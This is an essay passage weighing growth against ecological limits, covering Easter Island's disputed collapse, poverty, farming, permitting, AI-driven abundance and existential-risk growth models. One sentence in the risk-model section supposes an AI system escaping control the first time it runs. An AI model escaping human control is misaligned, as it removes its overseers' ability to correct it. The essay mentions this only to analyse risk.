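Deutsch's main example of a society that stopped solving problems is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, where Polynesian settlers carved hundreds of giant statues. He contrasts two television presenters who went there. Jacob Bronowski, in *The Ascent of Man* (1973), saw a culture that never learned to make progress. In 2000 David Attenborough presented the island as a miniature Earth whose people had used up their resources, and warned that the rest of the world could do the same. Deutsch agrees with Bronowski, and writes in a Nautilus essay, *Not Merely the Finest TV Documentary Series Ever Made*, that the recipe for doom is "too few ideas" rather than too many people. He thinks that as disaster approached, the islanders put ever more effort into statues because they did not know how to do anything else.

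Both readings assume that there was a disaster. In *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026), Marshall recounts the version that Jared Diamond's *Collapse* made famous, in which the islanders caused their own downfall. About 15,000 people supposedly cut down the forest, then starved and fought until only a few thousand remained in the 1600s.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) tested this story in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* by sequencing the DNA of 15 islanders who probably lived before the 1860s. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations because they descend from fewer ancestors. The team simulated many possible histories and found that a crash that killed half or more of the people did not fit the DNA. The best match was a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s. Peruvian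 slave raiders then took a third of the islanders, and smallpox reduced the population to about 110.

Easter Island may never have had as many as 15,000 people, so its population may not have collapsed. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the stone-covered gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes. The University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'* reports that the gardens could have supported only a few thousand people.

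Some researchers still think the population fell before Europeans arrived. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) links several declines, each lasting generations, to changes in climate and the loss of palm trees. Smaller declines of this kind could be compatible with the DNA evidence, which rules out only a severe crash.

Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, attribute the loss of the island's forest to both people and rats. The islanders cleared land for crops, and the rats that had come with them ate the palm nuts. Losing 95% of the seeds was enough to stop the forest growing back. The palms took about 70 years to bear fruit, according to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals*. As the soil became poorer, the islanders began covering their fields with stones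 to enrich it.

This evidence undermines both Attenborough's warning and Deutsch's use of the island. The islanders invented a new way of farming, so they were able to solve problems. About a tenth of their ancestry is Native American and dates from roughly 1250 to 1430, so somebody had crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean, although the DNA cannot show in which direction. That complicates Bronowski's question of why the islanders could not leave. The island better supports Deutsch's general view that people can survive a severe ecological loss by changing how they live. But the palm is extinct, and the islanders could not have brought it back, however inventive they were.

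### Growth, poverty and health

For most of history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Even Naudé (2026), who attacks the pursuit of endless growth in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, accepts that human prosperity improved significantly only after growth took off in the late eighteenth century. The share of children who died before five fell from more than four in ten in 1800 to fewer than four in a hundred in 2023. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, after adjusting for prices in each country. Their number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, or from 43% of the world's people to 10%. Most of the fall was in Asian countries with fast-growing economies, while the number in sub-Saharan Africa rose.

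Growth explains only part of the improvement in health. Costa Ricans live about two years longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income, and vaccines and clean water are cheap. But rich countries developed most of the vaccines, so poor countries also benefit from growth elsewhere.

Three dollars a day is a very low poverty line. In 2021 the economist Max Roser used a line of $30 a day and calculated that the world economy would have to become about five times larger for poverty to be as rare worldwide as it is in Denmark, even if every country shared its income as equally as Denmark does.

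Researchers who start from people's needs instead of their incomes reach a very different answer. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculated in 2020 that ten billion people could live decently in 2050 on about 149 exajoules a year, less than 40% of what consumers use today. Their standard for a decent life includes 60 square metres of housing for a family of four, enough food, 50 litres of water per person a day, health care, schooling, phones, a shared computer and several thousand kilometres of travel a year. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated in 2024 that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and materials the world now uses.

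These estimates assume that everyone has very efficient homes, vehicles and appliances, and that nobody consumes much more than anyone else. In the 2020 study, each person gets 15 square metres of living space, less than a quarter of what the average American has. The economist Branko Milanovic considers such equality politically impossible. He calculated in 2017 that giving everyone the world's average income would lower the incomes of 86% of people in rich countries. Hickel replies that people need less income when public services provide housing, transport and health care. This answers part of the objection, but people would still have to accept smaller homes and fewer flights.

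The needs-based estimates show that planetary limits do not force anyone to live in poverty, but they do not show that voters would choose the arrangement described. Benedikt Bruckner and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lifting over a billion people out of extreme poverty would raise the world's carbon emissions by only 1.6 to 2.1%. The increase would be small because these people would still consume very little. Reaching Roser's standard would take far more energy, and nearly all of it would have to be clean.

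A rich country that stopped growing might also harm its own poor. Naudé describes the economist Hans Christoph Binswanger's argument that capitalism can only grow or shrink. Firms borrow to invest and need rising sales to repay their loans, so without growth many would fail. Post-growth economists have built models of stable economies without growth, but no country has tried one. This danger is a good reason not to aim for zero growth, but a much weaker objection to a cap on environmental damage, since firms could still expand by selling things that do little harm.

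### Farming that spares nature

The poor could become much richer within ecological limits if each person needed less of nature. In *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), Brand, Brook and sixteen co-authors expect this to happen. They want people to live in cities, use nuclear and other concentrated sources of clean energy, and grow food on as little land as possible, leaving more land wild. They reject the older environmental ideal of living in harmony with nature, because people who depend directly on forests and wild animals tend to use them up. They also regard fixed physical limits to consumption as too theoretical to matter in practice.

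Farming is the best evidence that advocates of growth have. Crawford notes that cereal yields have doubled since 1972, while the land used has grown by less than 10%. At the old yields, today's harvest would need extra land about the size of Australia.

That comparison exaggerates how much land higher yields have saved. Without them, grain would have cost more and people would have fed less of it to animals. In 2013, James Stevenson and colleagues allowed for such responses when assessing the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. They estimated that it had kept 18 to 27 million hectares out of farming by 2004, roughly the area of the United Kingdom.

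The difference is a form of rebound. Suppose yields rise by 25% and the cost of the crop falls in proportion. If demand has an elasticity of 0.3, as it might for a staple food, farmers need 14% less land. If it has an elasticity of 2, as it might for one country's palm oil exports, they need 25% more. Higher yields can therefore reduce the total land farmed worldwide while still leading to deforestation near the farms that achieve them.

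Where governments protect the land that farmers no longer need, intensive farming seems to be good for wildlife. In a 2011 study, Ben Phalan and colleagues compared the numbers of birds and trees on different kinds of land in Ghana and northern India. They found that most species would have larger populations if farmers grew the same amount of food intensively on a small area and left the rest wild than if they farmed a larger area less intensively.

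Protecting forests made a large difference in Brazil. Between 2004 and 2012 the government used satellites to catch illegal clearing in the Amazon and expanded reserves, and from 2006 the main soybean traders refused to buy from newly cleared land there. Yearly deforestation fell by more than 80% while the soybean harvest grew. Clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021 after enforcement weakened, then fell to about 5,800 in 2025 after a new government resumed enforcement. Farming methods changed far too little in those years to explain such swings.

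Intensive farming can also move the damage elsewhere. High yields usually depend on fertiliser, and farmers already use more than twice as much nitrogen as the planetary boundary allows. Fish farming can do the same. Crawford points out that seafood production has tripled since *The Limits to Growth* warned about declining catches. But the wild catch has hardly grown since the late 1980s. Most of the increase since then has come from fish farms, some of which pollute the surrounding water or feed their stock on wild fish.

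### Rules that block clean energy and homes

Ecomodernists want governments to build a great deal, but building has become slow in rich countries. The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue in *Abundance* (2025) that laws written to protect the environment now contribute to the delays. These laws helped people to stop destructive motorways and dams in the 1970s, but opponents now use them against wind farms, power lines and flats. Klein and Thompson want the left to care as much about what government gets built as about what it prevents.

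Advocates of abundance can cite many projects delayed or blocked by reviews and lawsuits. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, and opponents can sue if a study leaves something out. Full studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The developers of SunZia, a power line that carries wind energy out of New Mexico, spent about 17 years getting approval. In 2023 a court blocked student housing in Berkeley under California's version of the law, partly because the university had not studied how much noise the students might make. California's legislature then changed the law. People in city flats usually drive less and use less energy for heating than people in suburban houses, so blocking flats can increase emissions.

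Environmental critics answer that the law is not the main cause of delay. Fewer than 1% of the federal decisions covered by the Act require a full study, and many reviews are slow because agencies have too few staff. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 gigawatts of American power and storage projects were waiting to connect to the grid, mostly because of how grid operators handle applications. These points are fair, but the projects that require a full study include many of the large power lines that a clean grid needs.

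A more serious criticism is that faster approval helps dirty projects too. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling that narrowed environmental reviews concerned a Utah railway for carrying crude oil. That year California exempted most new urban housing from review, but also many advanced factories. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, while his administration was holding up offshore wind farms. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, argues that the abundance movement gives too little attention to who gains from removing rules.

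Much of this dispute is about procedure. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to describe the harm a project would do but does not limit that harm. A government could therefore shorten reviews and still cap total emissions. Removing protections such as the Endangered Species Act, however, would allow certain kinds of damage that are now forbidden outright.

Firm limits on pollution can also block homes when governments allocate the permitted pollution badly. The Netherlands has to protect its nature reserves from nitrogen pollution, much of which comes from livestock. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court threw out a permit scheme that relied on future cuts in pollution, and about 18,000 construction projects stalled. Construction causes only a tiny part of the nitrogen pollution, but the limit allowed no more. If the government had let builders buy pollution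 rights from farmers earlier, they could have built most of the homes without exceeding the limit.

### AI as the source of plenty

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI to bring "radical abundance". In interviews he has described AI helping scientists to cure most diseases and develop cheap clean energy, perhaps from fusion. Cheap energy would then relieve other shortages. Dry countries, for example, could desalinate seawater. The physics is sound. Desalination takes about three kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the fresh water people withdraw would take about 12,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 40% of current world electricity use. An automated economy could supply that, although pumping the water inland would take more energy.

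AI could therefore remove many kinds of scarcity, but not all. It cannot make more land or bring back most extinct species, and clean energy still produces waste heat. If Hassabis is right about how much AI can do, cheap production would also weaken the economic case against protecting nature, because environmental limits would delay a fast-growing economy only slightly.

Whether AI would produce this kind of plenty is a separate question. Hassabis says that fair distribution is a political matter. Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start online in 2022, is much more willing to leave the outcome to markets. Its supporters want to develop AI as fast as possible. They argue that life tends to capture and use ever more energy, and that free markets direct this growth better than any planner could. But life's tendency to use more energy is not a reason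 to encourage that growth.

The investor Marc Andreessen argues for markets in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to other people. He also argues that competition forces companies to cut prices, so the poor eventually get phones and antibiotics too, and that no planner would have known how to make all these things.

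Nordhaus's estimate counts the benefits to people who buy the products and leaves out harm to anyone else. Markets also serve people according to what they can pay. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because the patients were too poor to buy it. Production resumed in 2001, after campaigners put pressure on the company and after another firm began selling the same compound in a cream for women's facial hair. This problem could worsen if AI replaces most workers, because people without wages or investments would have little influence over what the machines made.

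Andreessen lists sustainability among the ideas he says have demoralised society. He wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then increase that level a thousandfold. Americans use about nine kilowatts each on average. A thousand times that for everyone alive would total about 74,000 terawatts, equal to 60% of the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. This would warm the planet by about 36°C, according to the heat balance, even if all the energy came from fusion. The plan could work only if people used nearly all the energy off Earth.

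### Who would accept a cap

Suppose scientists proved that an ice sheet would melt if carbon dioxide stayed above 450 ppm. Ecomodernists could accept a cap at that level because they already want to replace fossil fuels. Klein and Thompson could accept it too, as could most people whose main concern is poverty, if rich countries made the first cuts. These groups disagree with advocates of strict limits about how near the limits are, how much output fits within them and who should cut back. Hassabis's hopes for AI are also compatible with a cap.

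Deutsch and Crawford might accept the cap as a way to gain time, but they would reject a permanent duty to live within limits fixed in advance. They would expect people to learn how to remove the carbon dioxide or protect the ice, and then to raise the cap. Daly's rules leave some room for this, because a society that becomes better at absorbing its waste can safely produce more of it. The two sides disagree about how much risk to take before anyone knows whether the solution will work.

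Accelerationists who trust the market to decide would have to oppose the cap itself. Without a cap or a tax in its place, companies would have no commercial reason to leave cheap coal in the ground, and more capable AI would help them dig it up.

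## Whether to aim for a lasting state or a safe path

People on both sides of the argument about limits want civilisation to last. Over centuries, a society could pursue that goal by aiming for a condition it can keep up indefinitely, such as Daly's steady-state economy, or by passing through an unsustainable condition that it expects to lead to a safer one.

### A rocket in mid-air

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues for aiming at a safe path. He is concerned with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. He compares civilisation to a rocket, which can stand on the launch pad for years and coast through space for far longer, but cannot stay in mid-air. A pilot who saved fuel by burning just enough to hover would crash when the tank ran dry, so it is safer to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's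 gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity likewise "needs to pursue a sustainable trajectory" rather than a sustainable state.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 50 years' worth of coal at its present rate of use, and that building a complete clean energy system would take 20 years' worth on top of normal use. If the country builds the system over ten years, it burns coal three times as fast as usual and has 20 years' worth left. If it waits more than 20 years to start, the coal runs out before the system is finished.

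Bostrom wants civilisation to reach "technological maturity", the point at which people have nearly as much productive power and control over nature as physics allows. He counts a permanent halt far below that level as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone is comfortable, because far fewer people would ever live. A population of one billion on Earth for another billion years would add up to about 10^16 lives, whereas he estimates that settling space would allow at least 10^32. Anyone who doubts that creating extra happy people is a moral gain has much less reason to regard a comfortable halt as a disaster.

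The comparison with a rocket suits today's economy, which runs largely on finite fuels and is threatened by nuclear weapons. It suits a true steady state less well. An economy that followed Daly's rules would be more like a rocket that had landed, because it would not be using up its fuel as a hovering rocket does.

Bostrom also does not say that faster is always better. He admits that nobody knows the right rate of burn for a civilisation. He worries that people might discover an easily made weapon that has no defence before they have the institutions to control it. Because settling space would take billions of years, he considers even a delay of several million years brief.

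### Four long-term paths

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible futures into four kinds. The paper does not derive rules for using resources, but each kind of future suggests one.

| Path | What happens | What it suggests for resource use now |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Civilisation stays broadly as it is | Follow Daly's rules, since the same stocks must serve every later generation |
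| Catastrophe | A disaster kills many people or destroys industry | Leave survivors some fertile soil and easily reached fuel and ore |
| Technological transformation | AI, biotechnology or atom-by-atom manufacturing changes how people live | Use finite resources where they help to reach the breakthrough safely |
| Astronomical | People or their machines settle other worlds | Keep enough in reserve to build settlements that can survive without Earth |

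Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expect either a catastrophe or a transformation well before then. This is a good reason not to call any arrangement permanent, but it hardly matters to a government choosing a policy for the next five hundred years.

The possibility of catastrophe gives a more practical reason to conserve. Baum and colleagues think survivors of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would probably recover farming but might never recover industry. Industry has arisen independently only once, in Britain, and people have since burned the cheapest fossil fuels and mined the richest ores. Survivors could, however, salvage metal from ruined cities, dam rivers for power, and find books explaining how things worked. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect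 that successive civilisations would be smaller, mainly for lack of fossil fuels. Coal near the surface is therefore worth leaving in the ground for survivors to use, quite apart from the climate.

Whether delay matters on the last two paths depends on what eventually stops growth. If civilisation expands until it fills all the space it can reach, starting a century late doesn't change its final size. But a late start does leave it smaller if growth must stop at a fixed date, when the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

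Exponential growth would not last even in space. A civilisation spreading outwards at a constant speed occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After t years, the volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. The astronomical path therefore also leads to something close to a much larger steady state.

### When faster progress is safer

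If civilisation is in a dangerous stretch, hurrying through it might be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out when this is true. In their model, if the yearly risks of a man-made catastrophe add up to X over all future years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if X is finite, which requires the yearly risk to eventually fall towards zero.

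Suppose that at today's pace the world needs 100 years to reach technology that makes it safe, and faces a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year until then. The table shows the total risk under three assumptions about where the danger comes from. In the last row, developing technologies twice as fast triples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to test them properly.

| Source of the danger | Today's pace | Twice the pace | Progress stops now |
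|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that already exist | 18% | 10% | 86% within 1,000 years |
| Each new technology as it arrives | 18% | 18% | None |
| New technologies, with haste adding to the danger | 18% | 26% | None |

The case for speed therefore depends on the assumption that danger comes from the technology a society has rather than from developing more. Nuclear arsenals fit that assumption well, but an AI system that might escape control the first time someone runs it fits the other two rows better. The world faces both kinds of danger, so no single row describes it.

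This arithmetic assumes that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain why it might be, using a model in which a planner divides potential output between consumption and safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that people consume. In their main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, x halves, so the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼ and falls by half.

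In the model, people are poor at first, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. If today's risk is set at about 0.1% a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance that catastrophe never happens is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

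Those figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Long-term survival in the model requires that doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by more than half, and that society can lower the risk without cutting consumption. According to *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that an earlier version blamed the danger on consumption when technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version ties the danger to technology, and its authors think it answers his criticism.

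The assumption about policy, that a planner weighs safety against consumption correctly and acts for the whole world, is harder to defend. In a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman and others objected that real governments compete. Fear of being conquered can drive a country to build dangerous weapons however rich it is. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh adds, in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that companies profit from new capabilities but capture little of the benefit of safeguards. Growth left to the market may therefore increase danger faster than protection.

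Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how this could reverse their result. In one example, technology increases the danger while protection improves only with time. Slow growth then leaves some chance of survival, but sufficiently fast growth reduces it to zero. Much environmental protection depends on time in this way, since treaties take years to negotiate and faster research does not make forests regrow faster.

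A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that risk must be "outrun", but it also quotes the paper's exception: if experiments become more dangerous as their pace rises, there is a safest speed, and going faster than that adds to the total risk.

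Their results concern technology rather than throughput, so they count against freezing research but not against capping carbon dioxide emissions or land use. A country could impose such caps and still develop vaccines, better reactors and ways to detect pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from the stricter regulation that richer people choose.

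### Other civilisations

Knowing how other technological civilisations had fared would help, but nobody has ever observed one. Some astronomers find that surprising, because the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old and a civilisation whose settlers sent out settlers of their own could cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The puzzle of why nobody seems to have done so is called the Fermi paradox.

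Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth cannot last. Fast-growing civilisations use up their resources and either collapse or slow down. The galaxy could then contain many slow-growing civilisations that have not reached Earth, as well as the remains of collapsed ones. Haqq-Misra and Baum propose looking in the solar system for small probes that either kind might have sent.

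Limits on a planet explain less of the silence than this suggests. A civilisation that started with one star and doubled the number it had settled every million years, a growth rate of about 0.00007% a year, would reach more than 100 billion stars in 37 million years. A civilisation that could not sustain 2% economic growth could still spread much faster than one doubling every million years. The explanation also has to apply to every civilisation, because a single exception could have filled the galaxy.

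Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that there are many other explanations, including that intelligent life is extremely rare. Their evidence from Earth has also weakened, because it relied partly on the supposed collapse of Easter Island. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) infers that, if Haqq-Misra and Baum are right, any lasting civilisation will probably have a steady-state or post-growth economy. This follows only for growth in the use of physical resources.

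In 2018 the astrophysicist Adam Frank and colleagues used simple equations to model how a civilisation and its planet might change together. In the model, a population grows by harvesting energy, which alters the planet. As the planet moves away from its original state, more people die. The population can also switch to an energy source that does less damage.

The equations produced three main kinds of outcome. In a soft landing, the population and the planet settle smoothly into a new balance. In a die-off, the population overshoots what the altered planet can support, and many people die before it levels out. In a collapse, the population falls rapidly towards zero. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), a follow-up study, describes die-offs and collapses as broad classes of behaviour. In some of the 2018 runs, the population collapsed even though it switched to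 the cleaner source, because it switched too late and the planet went on changing by itself.

These models show that a late switch can fail, which matters for any path that relies on cleaning up afterwards. We can't use them to estimate how often it fails, because Frank and his colleagues had no other civilisations to measure. The share of runs that end in collapse depends on the equations and starting values they chose.

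### Choosing between the two aims

A society that aims for a lasting state might stop growing while it is still in danger. Natural disasters are the lesser worry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a thousand years. If the man-made risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over the same period would be 63%. A steady-state society could reduce that risk without growth by disarming, but it might also need to invent new defences against engineered diseases.

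That is a strong objection to halting invention. It is much weaker against a limit on throughput, as is Deutsch's case against sustainability, because Daly's steady state and Mill's stationary state both allow new inventions.

If a society aiming for a safe path exceeds its limits on the way, it takes a different gamble, betting that it can undo the damage and reach its destination. It could in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air, though at great cost, but it could not bring back a lost species or quickly regrow an ice sheet. On Earth, waste heat would also eventually force it to stop increasing its energy use.

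Failing to reach safety could be worse for a society that has overshot its limits. Suppose a society that stays within them has an 80% chance of reaching safety at the first attempt and, if it fails, its survivors have a 50% chance of getting there later. Its overall chance is 90%. Overshoot might raise the first chance to 85% but use up what the survivors would need, cutting their chance to 30%. The overall chance would then fall to 89.5%, even though the first attempt was more likely to succeed.

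Temporary overshoot is easiest to defend when it produces something specific, such as when a government burns extra coal to build a clean energy system. The government can check each year how much of the system is working, and stop burning the extra coal if construction falls behind. It can't check its progress this way if it burns the coal to hasten technological maturity, because nobody knows how far away that is.
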